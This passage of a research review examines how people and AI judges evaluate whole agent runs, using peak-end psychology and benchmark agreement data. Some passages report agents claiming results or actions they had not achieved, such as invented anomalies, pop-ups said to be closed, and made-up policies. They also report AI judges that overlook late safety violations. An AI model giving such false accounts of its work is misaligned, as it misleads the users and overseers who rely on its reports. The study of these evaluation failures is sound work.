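The 12.2-second time constant cannot apply unchanged to an annotator reading a log. It would give a step read two minutes before the end less than one ten-thousandth of the weight of the last step, and people remember more than that. The general pattern might still hold, with recent steps counting more and a weak final step lowering the overall impression. Whether it does will depend on how much the annotator relies on a running impression instead of going back to check.

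An experiment with monkeys suggests that memory affects peaks and endings differently. Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues (2014), in *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, gave three rhesus monkeys a series of small juice rewards, then let them either repeat the series or take a familiar alternative. The later the largest reward came, the more the monkeys valued the series. They also valued rewards of 2-2-2-8 more than 2-2-2-8-1, even though the second series contains more juice. A large peak had no extra appeal in the standard task, but it did when the researchers added a four-second blank delay before the choice.

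Three monkeys drinking juice are only distantly comparable to a person reading a log, but the result fits the idea that people rely on peaks when they can't hold the whole sequence in mind, and that endings have an advantage even when they can. Fredrickson and Kahneman's finding that students gave even less weight to length when they ranked films from memory also fits this idea. If the idea is right, keeping the log open might reduce the influence of a single dramatic step more than that of the agent's closing message.

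### When length counts

Comparing two runs draws attention to their differences, including their length when one takes 12 steps and the other takes 45. Researchers have directly debated whether such a comparison overcomes duration neglect. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When does duration matter in judgment and decision making?*, argued that the questions used in earlier experiments had partly produced the neglect.

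Ariely and Loewenstein ran four parallel studies to test two explanations for why people give duration little weight when they rate an experience. The first is conversational norms, the unspoken rules about what an answer should contain. Someone who asks how painful a colonoscopy was usually wants to hear how bad it got, so it is normal to leave out how long it lasted. The second is that people rate an experience against a standard for experiences of its kind, which can hide the effect of duration. They found that people paid more attention to duration when the way they answered relied less on conversational norms or on a standard of comparison.

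Kahneman disagreed with parts of this. In a reply they then wrote together, *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000) agree that people take duration into account when something makes it stand out. For example, someone choosing between a five-day first-class cruise and a two-week tourist-class cruise will weigh length against comfort. They also agree that duration matters more when the same person judges many episodes of different lengths.

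Their remaining disagreement is about which experiments resemble life. Kahneman argues that when length varies from one episode to the next, participants can take this as a hint that length ought to matter. In ordinary life, he says, people evaluate one event at a time and later choose by the memory of that evaluation. His co-authors reply that people constantly trade duration against other things, such as when they pick a route home or decide whether to cook. They add that a difference is most noticeable when people explicitly compare two options. In one of their experiments, people judged painful episodes one at a time by how much money they would want for going through them, and duration still had a clear effect.

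Kahneman and his co-authors disagree about choices as well as ratings. Kahneman reports that a month after their colonoscopy, 89 patients said whether they would prefer a colonoscopy or a stomach X-ray in future. Their preference correlated 0.01 with how long the procedure had taken. His co-authors answer that many of the patients had received drugs that distort the sense of time, and that peaks and ends also explained less than 4% of the variance in these choices. Kahneman points to the clinicians, who neglected duration although they had taken no drugs. The clinicians are good evidence about ratings, but the choice data are too weak to show that people neglect duration when they choose.

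Much of Kahneman's objection doesn't apply to agent runs, because people who label preference data repeatedly compare pairs, as in the experiments where duration had an effect. They therefore seem unlikely to neglect duration completely if the interface shows both runs side by side with their step counts. But people evidently don't always use a comparison that is available to them. Liersch and McKenzie note that Varey and Kahneman's readers could also compare dozens of episodes of visibly different lengths, and duration added only those 3 percentage points. The students in the cold-water experiment chose directly between two trials, and many still took the longer one.

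Ariely and Loewenstein also make a prediction that doesn't involve time. Suppose people look at many unpleasant pictures, each with a stated payment for viewing it, and later choose between pairs of them from memory. Ariely and Loewenstein predict that people would neglect the payments because the pictures are much more vivid. On this view, duration is one of several things people overlook when something else holds their attention. Someone reading an agent's log could likewise overlook the number of steps because they are attending to error messages and the final result.

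Reviewers who notice how long a run is may still disagree about whether the length is good or bad. Longer pain is worse for everyone, but 33 extra steps may look thorough to one reviewer and wasteful to another.

### Feelings or information

An annotator might answer "Which agent did the better job?" differently from "Which agent would you rather have worked with?" Zauberman, Diehl and Ariely (2006) studied this kind of difference between questions in *Hedonic versus informational evaluations*. People who rated their feelings preferred experiences that improved over time more strongly than people who made an evaluative judgment did. Zauberman and colleagues infer that the later parts of an experience weigh more when people report feelings.

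This may help explain why some earlier studies found that people gave more weight to the beginning and others found more weight on the end. The weights also depended on whether people were describing an experience or making a prediction, and on whether they were judging the experience or its source. An annotator who decides which agent is better is judging a source, and if developers want to know which agent will do well next time, she is also predicting. Asking for an informational judgment should make a good ending count for less, though annotators may still prefer runs that improve.

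Together with the experiments on payments, this suggests that the psychology of remembered experience should apply most to a user who has struggled through a task with an agent, has no log to consult and is asked how it went. It should apply least to a reviewer who has the complete record, knows what each kind of step is worth and has time to check. Most annotators are somewhere in between. The reviewer of the date bug has both logs, but she may skim the 45 steps too fast to weigh them, and she has no common unit for comparing a careless deletion with a helpful summary. In such conditions, people seem to average the steps or rely on a few moments more readily than they add up the value of every step.

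### Ratings of conversations

Studies of dialogue systems are closer to the case of agent runs, because a judge has to combine several turns into one judgment of how helpful the system was. Two of these studies reach opposite conclusions about which turns matter most. In both, people played the system, so the results reflect how people judge help in conversation more than how they react to AI.

*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) studied 40 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Five outside annotators read each conversation, rated three of the recommender's responses and then gave an overall impression from 1 to 5. A successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than earlier turns did. When annotators explained their ratings, 10.8% of the comments mentioned success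 at the end, such as a good recommendation after several failures.

Late success also made up for a slow start. Annotators marked a conversation as efficient if the recommender made a suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges. Of the inefficient conversations, 64% still received a satisfactory overall rating. Siro and colleagues found from the comments that annotators forgave the extra turns as long as the user eventually got a suggestion. An annotator with the same attitude would forgive agent B for searching the wrong folder.

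This may be an effect of outcomes rather than endings. The conversations were meant to find a film, and a successful suggestion in the last turn means that they did. Someone who cared only about the result would give that turn the most weight wherever it came. Agent runs have the same problem, since the last few steps usually show whether the task succeeded. The ending's influence is much easier to interpret in the cold-water experiment because the ending there achieved nothing.

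Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* that the beginning of a conversation carried more weight in users' overall ratings. They collected 1,131 conversations in which users brought their own questions and another person searched the web for answers. The users rated each reply and then the whole conversation. The researchers tried to predict, from the ratings of single replies, which of two conversations the same user had rated higher. Their predictions improved when they gave earlier replies more weight, and a reply's position was more useful than its length or how satisfying it was.

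A plain average of the user's own ratings of the replies predicted the preferred conversation 86.6% of the time, and weighting the ratings by position raised this only slightly, to 87.8%. The conversations had only about three replies each, so there was little middle for users to overlook. Because users had just rated every reply, they may also have been more likely to average the ratings than someone who gives only an overall verdict.

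The two results may be compatible if the most important turn comes early in one kind of conversation and late in the other. A user searching for information often asks the main question first and smaller ones afterward, so the first answer may determine how useful the conversation was. A film recommendation succeeds when the user accepts a film, which tends to happen late. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, someone judging an agent run would give the most weight to the step that decides whether the task succeeds, and would follow the peak-end rule only when that step is also the most striking one or the last.

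Chu and colleagues also had groups of three outsiders read the conversations and rate them as they thought the user would. On a five-point scale, the outsiders' median rating matched the user's own for 39% of replies and 33% of whole conversations. Counting the top two ratings as one raised these figures to 68% and 62%. When a user had rated one conversation above another, the outsiders' ratings gave the same order roughly three quarters of the time. Where users and outsiders disagreed most, much of the difference came from replies that users found too short and outsiders did not. Outsiders who read the full text can therefore miss part of what made a conversation good or bad for the user, and they miss slightly more when they judge the conversation as a whole.

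## How reliably are whole agent runs judged today?

Some researchers who build agent leaderboards and benchmarks have collected human judgments of actual runs, and they report how long people took and how often two people agreed. Agreement is only part of reliability, because judges who agree can share a bias. In the cold-water experiment, for example, most students chose the option with more pain. So peaks and ends may affect people's judgments of runs even when they agree. If they often disagree, a learning algorithm would be training partly on noise.

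### Votes and expert reviews

Public arenas collect judgments as votes. In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) paid people to submit tasks that require using websites. Two randomly chosen language models carried out each task in separate browsers. The user saw both final answers, a log of each agent's steps and an animation of its browser, and voted for one side or a tie. Anupam and colleagues kept 109 votes from 98 people and ranked five language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those votes. The users also read the logs and marked steps that had gone wrong.

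*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a similar arena for agents that operate a whole desktop. Judges watch replays of both runs and see both final results without knowing which systems produced them. They can choose a side, declare a tie, reject both or abstain. Three people judge a random share of the comparisons so the operators can measure agreement. The arena gives less weight to people who often vote faster than anyone could have read the results, and to people who favor the left-hand side. The paper gives only illustrative and simulated numbers, so it doesn't show how well this works. Kovuru and Jannu warn that in a young arena a few people cast most of the votes, and that often the only judge of a comparison is the person who set the task.

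Expert reviewers usually look at one run at a time and describe or label what happened. For *AutoLibra*, Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025) collected one written comment on each complete run. Five of the paper's authors wrote most of the comments. They read the runs as text, step by step, and had to name specific good or bad behaviors. A language model then split each comment into separate points and found only one or two per run on average. This fits the idea that people judge a run by a few moments, although reviewers may notice more than they write down.

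The time people spend depends on what they have to do. Anupam and colleagues asked new participants to compare the two runs for 25 of the tasks, and each choice took 57 seconds on average. At that speed, someone comparing the two attempts at the date bug would have one second for each of the 57 steps. The reviewers in AutoLibra took less than five minutes per run. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each of 225 runs by industrial maintenance agents, looking for invented or unsupported claims. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), reviewers needed about 15 minutes to check whether a long screen recording satisfied an instruction.

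In *Counsel*, by Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), three professional data scientists took even longer. They spent about 20 minutes on a customer-service run and 30 minutes on a data-analysis run, even though AI judges had already marked the suspicious steps. Pisupati and colleagues also cite a figure of about two hours for annotating a run on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A detailed review of one run can therefore take a hundred times as long as a quick vote between two runs, which takes about a minute.

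### How often two people agree

Anupam and colleagues found that two people's quick choices agreed 57.6% of the time, compared with about a third for random choices among three options. Most of the disagreement was about ties. When the researchers left out tie votes, agreement rose to 83%. They conclude that people differ mainly in how large a difference they need to see before they prefer one agent. But leaving out ties also removes many of the closest comparisons, so 83% is the agreement to expect when people see a clear difference.

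The same data allow a rough comparison between quick and slow judgments. The original users had set the tasks themselves and gone through the logs, in sessions that typically lasted about 35 minutes, while the quick judges were outsiders who spent a minute. The majority of the quick judges agreed with the original user on 63.2% of the tasks, and on every task once the researchers left out ties, so the majority never reversed a user's preference. With only 25 tasks, this is encouraging but weak evidence, and both groups could have overlooked the same things.

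Other studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, used kappa to check the labels in Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of tool-using runs for testing AI judges. Two people independently picked the better run in 291 pairs, following written criteria for each kind of task. Kappa was 0.86 for requests that raise safety concerns, 0.81 for tasks that test whether the agent should use its tools at all, 0.75 for recovery from errors and 0.71 for complex planning. If each side of a pair wins half the time, a kappa of 0.71 corresponds to 86% agreement and 0.86 to 93%.

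These figures are high, but they would probably be lower for ordinary pairs of runs. Wang and colleagues had AI judges score the runs beforehand and discarded cases that remained ambiguous. The runs were also fairly short, averaging about ten turns, and agreement was lowest in the two categories with the longest runs.

People also agree well when someone has already pointed them to a particular step. In Counsel, annotators decided whether each error an AI judge had flagged was real and correctly explained. On 15 runs that all three annotators labeled, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.78. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled each of 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. They agreed on 89.1% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They were given official solutions and labels from three AI models to consult, because people in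 pilot studies had been less consistent on complicated tasks. Neither figure measures how consistently people would choose between two complete runs without such help.

### Finding the step that mattered

Agreement is much lower when people have to find the important step themselves. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs for *LongRCA Bench*, with a median length of 145 steps. Twenty-two computer science students read the runs and named the earliest step that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. They knew each run had failed, and they had AI-written summaries of what happened where.

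More than one student gave an answer for 294 of the runs, making 310 pairs of answers. The two students named the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and their answers were within five steps of each other in 50.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, the answers were more than 20 steps apart. The students agreed more often on which part of the system was responsible, such as the planner or the agent that carried out the plan, with the same answer in 66.1% of pairs.

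Some of the disagreement comes from the definition. In one run, a travel-planning agent misread the nightly prices of several places to stay as totals for two nights. It recorded these prices at steps 73 to 77, with step 74 covering the place it finally chose. The official answer is step 73, but a student could reasonably have picked step 74. This kind of ambiguity can explain differences of a few steps, but hardly differences of more than 20.

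The travel run also shows why the decisive error is hard to find. Later checks corrected an arithmetic mistake in the budget but left the lodging price wrong. At least 48 steps followed the decisive error in half of the runs, and more than 100 did in 28.4% of them. A reviewer who works backward from the end therefore sees the error's effects long before finding the error.

Two reviewers can agree on which run is worse and disagree about what caused it to fail. But under the additive assumption, each judge has a value for every step, and students who place the fatal error 20 steps apart can't have similar values for those steps. Even if they voted the same way on every pair, there would be no single set of step values for an algorithm to recover from their votes.

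Agreement may also fall as the material gets longer. *RoboGaze* (2026) covers 914 AI-generated videos of robots handling objects, from about 5 to 149 seconds long. Two annotators independently marked the start, end and severity of every failure in each video. The table shows how well they agreed on detecting a failure (kappa), on its timing (average overlap between their marked time spans, where 1 means identical spans), and on its severity (alpha).

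| Length of video | Videos | Detecting a failure | Overlap of time spans | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 seconds | 619 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 15 to 40 seconds | 165 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 95 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Over 80 seconds | 35 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

All three measures fall at every step, although the annotators spent more time on longer videos. A review took about 24 times as long as the video, and the 14% of videos longer than 40 seconds took up nearly half of the labeling time. Length may not be the only cause, because many of the longest videos show two-armed robots, which could be harder to judge at any length. The videos are also generated by models, so their failures include objects that vanish or pass through each other, which no real agent run would contain.

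### Mistakes behind a good result

Badave and colleagues found it particularly hard to evaluate runs in which the agent reasoned correctly at first, used unsuitable tools in the middle and still happened to reach a correct result. They list this as an annotation difficulty but don't measure it. A reviewer who looks mainly at the result will miss the poor tool use, while one who reads the whole run has to decide how much to count a mistake that did no harm this time.

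A confident closing message can also hide a missing result from someone who reads only that message. In another run from the same collection, a user asked whether the water flow in a cooling unit had shown any anomalies in a certain week. The agent downloaded the data and started the anomaly detection tool, which returned no result. The agent still told the user in its closing message that there had been anomalies.

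In a much longer example from Lù and colleagues, the instruction asked for a logo containing a triangle, but the person making the recording drew a pentagon. The pentagon was on the canvas by step 38 of 115. The recoloring and exporting that followed were exactly as requested, so the recording looks like a success unless the reviewer compares the shape with the instruction.

People made 850 recordings for AgentHorizon, each an attempt to carry out a specific instruction. Reviewers checked them in several stages and excluded 327 (38%) because they could not resolve concerns about whether the recording was good enough to count as a success. Some of the excluded recordings probably did contain mistakes.

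The votes in BrowserArena raise a similar concern. The top-ranked model was DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the five that could not see the web pages as images. In a separate test, Anupam and colleagues found that it consistently told users it had closed pop-up banners when it could not identify them. Convincing reports of work it had not done may have helped it rank first. But the ranking is based on only 109 votes, with about 44 comparisons per model, and the researchers did not test whether voters had believed such reports.

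### AI judges

Because careful human review takes so long, developers often have a language model judge the runs. The AI judge's errors then go into training in place of human ones. On Plan-RewardBench, the best of 21 judges picked the better run 70% of the time on average across seven categories, where guessing would give 50%. No judge was best in every category. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on safety, at 84.8%, but only 45.8% on the hardest planning tasks with several user turns.

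Wang and colleagues found that the judges' accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) but fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for language models that read both runs together, and more gradual for reward models that score each run separately. The result above 32,000 tokens probably rests on few cases, since pairs in the category with the longest runs average only about 13,000 tokens. Newer models may also handle long inputs better.

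Wang and colleagues also found that in long conversations, judges often failed to penalize an agent for breaking a safety rule at the very end if it came after a series of harmless, successful turns. Under the peak-end rule, the violation would instead dominate the verdict, because it is both the worst moment and the last one.

Averaging the scores of individual turns would produce this kind of leniency. Suppose a harmless turn scores +1, a final refusal 0 and a violation −5, and two runs differ only in whether the agent refuses or complies at the end. After one harmless turn, the runs' averages differ by 2.5. After 19, they differ by only 0.25, and under the Bradley–Terry formula a judge would prefer the safer run just 56% of the time. A judge who added up the scores would prefer it 99% of the time in both cases, because the sums always differ by 5. Wang and colleagues did not test which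 rule the judges follow. Their own labels use a stricter rule that rates the whole run by its worst unsafe episode.

The AI judges also rewarded effort that achieved nothing. When a task needed no tools, they often penalized an efficient direct answer and preferred an agent that made unnecessary tool calls. When a tool failed, they tended to credit the agent for trying again, even if it repeated the same failing call. Extra steps improved the verdict in these cases, whereas people in the psychology experiments mostly ignored length. Wang and colleagues don't report how often these patterns occurred, so the effects could be large or small.

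A direct test would add useless steps to a good run and see whether a judge prefers the longer version. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) provides software that appends needlessly repeated steps to a correct run and records how often the judge picks the padded copy. It reports results only for written answers padded with repeated sentences, not for agent runs. A small language model with 7 billion parameters preferred the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each figure comes from only 40 judgments, so the English result amounts to three mistakes. This judge usually recognized plain repetition in a text, but an unnecessary database search in the middle of a run is harder to recognize because it looks like a useful step.

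AI judges do better on some other tests. In AgentHorizon, the judge decides whether one long recording, with a median length of 121 steps, satisfies an instruction. Lù and colleagues created the failures by pairing a recording with the instruction for a closely related task. On a subset chosen because it was difficult for three other models, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools that let it look up individual screenshots. It correctly accepted 71.8% of the successes and rejected 90.0% of the failures, an average of 80.9%. On the easier subset it reached 92.6%. Other judges made the opposite error, accepting too many failures. One smaller model that read the whole recording at once accepted 95.2% of the successes in the difficult subset but rejected only 43.9% of the failures.

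Whether AI judges are too lenient or too harsh seems to depend partly on the question. When Fan and colleagues asked models to label every step as helpful, neutral or harmful, the models leaned toward positive labels. But when Badave and colleagues asked a model to look for unsupported claims, it reported them in 79.1% of runs, compared with 68.3% for human reviewers. Models were even harsher on the robot videos. With ordinary instructions to reason step by step and report any failures, eight models found nothing wrong in only 17% of the videos that had no failures. A more elaborate procedure, which rechecked each suspected failure, raised this to 85%.

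Like people, AI judges have trouble finding the cause of a failure in a long run. In LongRCA Bench, the best method identified the exact step in 24.1% of runs, and the best existing method did so in 13.2%. Existing methods were right 30% to 36% of the time on an older collection with runs of about 22 steps, though its tasks also differed. Badave and colleagues observed that their AI judge was better at spotting problems in later steps, perhaps because it had more context by then. If this is common, AI judges would miss early mistakes more often than late ones, which is hard to reconcile with the leniency toward final safety violations. The two studies differ in their tasks and research questions, and neither reports accuracy by position in the run.

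Comparing AI judges with people is only as reliable as the human labels. On the 25 tasks from BrowserArena, GPT-4o agreed with the original user's vote 68% of the time when it saw the log and the animation, and 79% with only the log. The majority of the new human judges agreed with the original user 63.2% of the time. BrowserArena concludes that there is a sizable gap between AI and human preferences, but on this measure GPT-4o did at least as well as the people. In Counsel, the annotators accepted about 88% of the error locations that the strongest AI judge flagged and about 65% of its explanations. They reviewed only what the AI judges had flagged, so these figures don't count the errors that the judges missed.

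### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have taken an agent run, moved an error or a success to a different point, and measured which version people prefer. The studies of agreement measure how consistent people are, and the studies of AI judges measure how often a model's judgment differs from a label. Neither shows whether people penalize an agent more for deleting a file at step 40 than at step 10, or whether a clear closing summary offsets the penalty.

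Existing collections of runs can't easily answer this, because length, mistakes and success are related. Fan and colleagues drew their runs from four sets of tasks, and in three of them the failed runs were longer than the successful ones. On GAIA, a set of difficult research questions, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful runs averaged 4.0. If people preferred the shorter runs in such data, it might be because more of those runs succeeded. Endings are also related to success, as they were in the film-recommendation conversations.

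Researchers already have much of what such an experiment would need. KC's software can cut a run off halfway, remove a step or add repeated ones. Wang and colleagues made small changes to the text of good runs to create slightly worse versions. But both used their edits to test AI judges, and the edits introduce mistakes instead of moving the same mistake to different points in a run. People judged 291 of Wang and colleagues' pairs, but the paper reports only how often those people agreed with each other.

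## Which errors should be expected when people compare whole runs?

No one has run such an experiment yet, so the best guide to the mistakes people make when they compare runs is the psychology of remembered experience. It predicts five likely errors, some of which may be wrong. Calling them errors also assumes that there is a correct verdict, which is harder to define for an agent run than for the experience of holding a hand in cold water.

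### What counts as an error

The extra 30 seconds in the cold-water experiment produced nothing lasting, so there was no special reason to give the ending more weight. An agent's last steps, however, often produce what the user keeps. A user who asked for a bug fix keeps the repaired program and may never open the log. If one run ends with a working program and the other doesn't, a reviewer who judges mostly by that difference will usually pick the better run.

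We can count a judge's preference between two runs as an error when it differs from that of an imaginary reviewer who knows the value of every step, including its lasting effects, and adds these values up. She credits a line that fixes a date bug with everything the working program will be worth to its users. If an agent deletes a configuration file, she counts the full loss unless the agent restores the file, in which case she counts only the delay and the risk. She ignores when a step happens unless the timing changes its effects.

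A single step can still decide the verdict on a run when the values of all the steps are added up. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) rejects any run in which a customer-service agent breaks certain rules, however well the run turns out. In the imaginary reviewer's sum, such a violation has a negative value too large for the other steps to offset. A judge who rejects the run because of that step is right, even if she remembers nothing else about the run.

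The final state is therefore a large part of the standard but not all of it. On τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail requests, Cao and colleagues found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes. For example, agents invented policies or claimed to have taken actions they had not. GPT-5 did the initial judging, so some of these violations may be its mistakes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations in 48 of 58 perfectly scored runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but one common type was sending the user a message and calling a tool at the same time. That may not harm the user, and the imaginary reviewer would be unlikely to count it.

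Real annotators can't replace her, even if they read carefully. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tracks how an agent's chance of success changes during a run, which captures part of what each step was worth. A person with a software background read 40 runs without knowing how they had turned out and marked the mistakes. This reader avoided flagging successful runs, but mostly marked steps where the chance of success had already fallen or was not changing. The result comes from one reader, and the chance of success leaves out side effects and cost.

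### Good decisions and lucky outcomes

Outcome bias is easy to confuse with overweighting the ending, but it is a different error. It means judging a decision by how it turned out when the outcome gives no further evidence of the decision's quality. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same facts in both versions.

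The students were told to rate the decision itself and the thinking behind it, but across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't. Relying on the outcome therefore isn't always a bias. Someone who sees only an agent's result has good reason to suspect that a bad result came from bad decisions. A reviewer with the complete log has less reason to rely on the result, because she can see nearly everything the agent saw.

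Suppose two agents download the same package from a server that works 95% of the time, and the server fails for one of them. The imaginary reviewer prefers the run in which the download succeeded, because that run was worth more. If asked which agent made the better decision, she calls it a tie. This kind of luck should even out over many comparisons, but a preference for good endings would not, because it favors the same kind of run every time.

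*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) separates an agent's decisions from its luck. Nakayashiki wrote runs in which an agent chose either the more or the less reliable of two tools, then assigned each choice a success or a chance failure. Language models wrote lessons from these runs for their own later use. Models given a lesson from a run where the better tool failed by chance chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for models given an irrelevant note. The judges were AI models, but the same four combinations of choice and outcome would also reveal outcome bias in people.

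### Two pairs of runs

A numerical example makes the predictions more definite. Runs A and B reuse the numbers from Varey and Kahneman's discomfort lists, but here each number measures the harm done by one step. In both runs, an agent tidying a shared folder renames some files wrongly (2), overwrites a settings file (5) and deletes customer records (8). Run A ends there, but in run B the agent also moves the remaining files into folders that nobody asked for (4), which repairs nothing and does further, milder harm.

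In runs C and D, the numbers are benefits. Run C has six steps worth 3 each. In run D, the agent achieves nothing for three steps, then has an idea worth 6, followed by steps worth 1 and 5. All these values include lasting effects, so the totals correctly rank A above B and C above D.

| Run | Steps | Total | Average | Mean of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harm) | 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
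| B (harm) | 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| C (benefit) | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| D (benefit) | 0, 0, 0, 6, 1, 5 | 12 | 2 | 5.5 |

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the differences between these scores into probabilities. Between runs A and B, the one with the lower score wins because the scores measure harm.

| Judge's rule | Probability of choosing B over A | Probability of choosing D over C |
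|---|---|---|
| Add up the steps | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Average the steps | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Average the peak and the end | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Most learning algorithms assume that people judge a run by adding up the rewards of its steps. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) uses this additive formula to train robots. When five volunteers compared pairs of clips, the researchers displayed each clip's total reward only as a rough guide, reasoning that people don't judge by the total alone.

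The exact probabilities depend on the scale of the values. If every value were half as large, the peak-end judge would choose B with probability 0.73 instead of 0.88. The direction of each preference is more robust. With any weight w on the peak and 1 − w on the end, run B scores 4 + 4w, which is below run A's 8 unless the end gets no weight, and run D scores 5 + w, which is always above run C's 3.

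Averaging also slightly favors run B, but it favors run C over run D, while the peak-end rule favors D. The prediction for C and D is less certain because, in many studies, averages predict people's judgments about as well as peaks and ends do. A judge who combines the two rules would choose D only if the peak-end score had more than two sevenths of the total weight.

The rule doesn't specify which moment counts as the peak when a run contains both a harm and a benefit. Each pair avoids this problem by containing only harms or only benefits. In the date-bug example, Agent B both deleted a file and fixed the fault, so the rule's prediction depends on which of these the reviewer finds more intense.

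### Endings and striking moments

People will probably give the last steps more weight than their effects justify. Swapping the first and last steps of run D gives 5, 0, 0, 6, 1, 0. The total is still 12, but the mean of peak and end falls from 5.5 to 3, so a peak-end judge would choose the original order with probability 0.92. The imaginary reviewer would have no preference. To test the prediction, both versions must leave the same final state, because otherwise judges could also use the last steps to tell whether the task succeeded. The prediction is wrong if judges split evenly between runs reordered in this way.

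*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) anticipates that people who watch a run as a video will be biased toward its later and more intense parts, because they experience it over time. It also warns that judges may react to what an agent nearly achieved or seemed about to do, which could add even more weight to the ending of a run that stops just short of its goal. *OSReward* (2026) required annotators to read every screenshot, thought and action before deciding whether an agent had succeeded. This should weaken the bias, though annotators could still give the last step too much weight.

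One striking moment should also outweigh many small ones, as the brilliant idea in run D does. This effect should be strongest in long runs of similar steps, and when the judge can no longer consult the log. Researchers could test for the effect by adding more steps worth 3 to run C. Each added step would raise the run's total but leave its peak, end and average at 3. If run C won more votes as it grew, judges would be either taking the small steps into account or rewarding length.

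People may notice the most striking moments in a run and miss the errors that matter most. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. The participants missed small errors with large consequences. One participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. Ten of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes gave a wrong result. A judge may penalize a run for an alarming error message that did no harm and overlook a wrong price that made the whole answer useless.

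### Step count and small costs

If people neglect the number of steps, they will also neglect small harms that add up over a run. Forty unnecessary searches that each do the user 0.1 units of harm are as bad as one mistake that does 4 units, but no single search stands out.

The closest evidence comes from *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that book rides for Chinese-speaking users. Annotators read pairs of successful runs, without step counts, and chose the more efficient one. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices subtracted 0.245 from a run's score for each extra message to the user and 0.124 for each extra tool call, such as a search. The annotators evidently took length into account, and they minded extra messages about twice as much as extra tool calls.

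Another 22 pairs differed only in tool calls, and the votes split 11 to 11 between the run with fewer calls and the run with more. A second annotator made the same choice in 78% of such pairs, which would be unlikely if the choices were random, so the even split may not be neglect, though it looks like it. The annotators may have been judging whether the extra calls were useful, as the imaginary reviewer would. Most of the labels came from one person, so the figures could also reflect individual taste.

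Han and colleagues asked specifically about efficiency, which directs attention to waste. People will probably neglect wasted steps more when asked only which run was better, especially if the interface hides the tool calls. They will probably neglect them less when step counts are visible or they had to sit through the extra steps. A test could compare runs with the same result, peak and ending, where one has more plainly wasted steps. If people's preference for the shorter run grows steadily as the waste increases, they aren't neglecting those steps.

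### A mild close after harm

Run B illustrates the prediction that people will judge a harmful run less harshly if the agent goes on to do further, milder harm. The predicted error is to prefer a run that continues with pointless, slightly harmful tidying over one that stops after deleting the customer records. Preferring a run in which the agent restores the records is not an error, because that run really is better than one that stops after the deletion.

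The preference for the longer cold-water trial depended on noticeable relief, so the effect should grow as the added steps become milder compared with the worst one. It should shrink if judges see the added steps as further misconduct, as someone deciding whether an agent is safe to use again might well do. If most judges choose run A over run B, the prediction is wrong.

A test for errors in judging repairs needs added work that clearly repairs nothing, because people disagree about what makes a good repair. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, collected 1,130 comparisons between written plans for dealing with harm that an agent had caused. People tended to favor quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.15).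 With so little agreement, it would be hard to say which judges of a real repair were wrong.

### Improvement

People also seem to prefer runs that improve as they go. This doesn't follow from the peak-end rule, so it needs a separate test. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 6, 4 and 3, 2, 1, 6, 4 have the same total, peak and end, but the first rises steadily to its peak while the second declines at first. Judges who like improvement should prefer the first. If judges split evenly between the two, that would count against the prediction.

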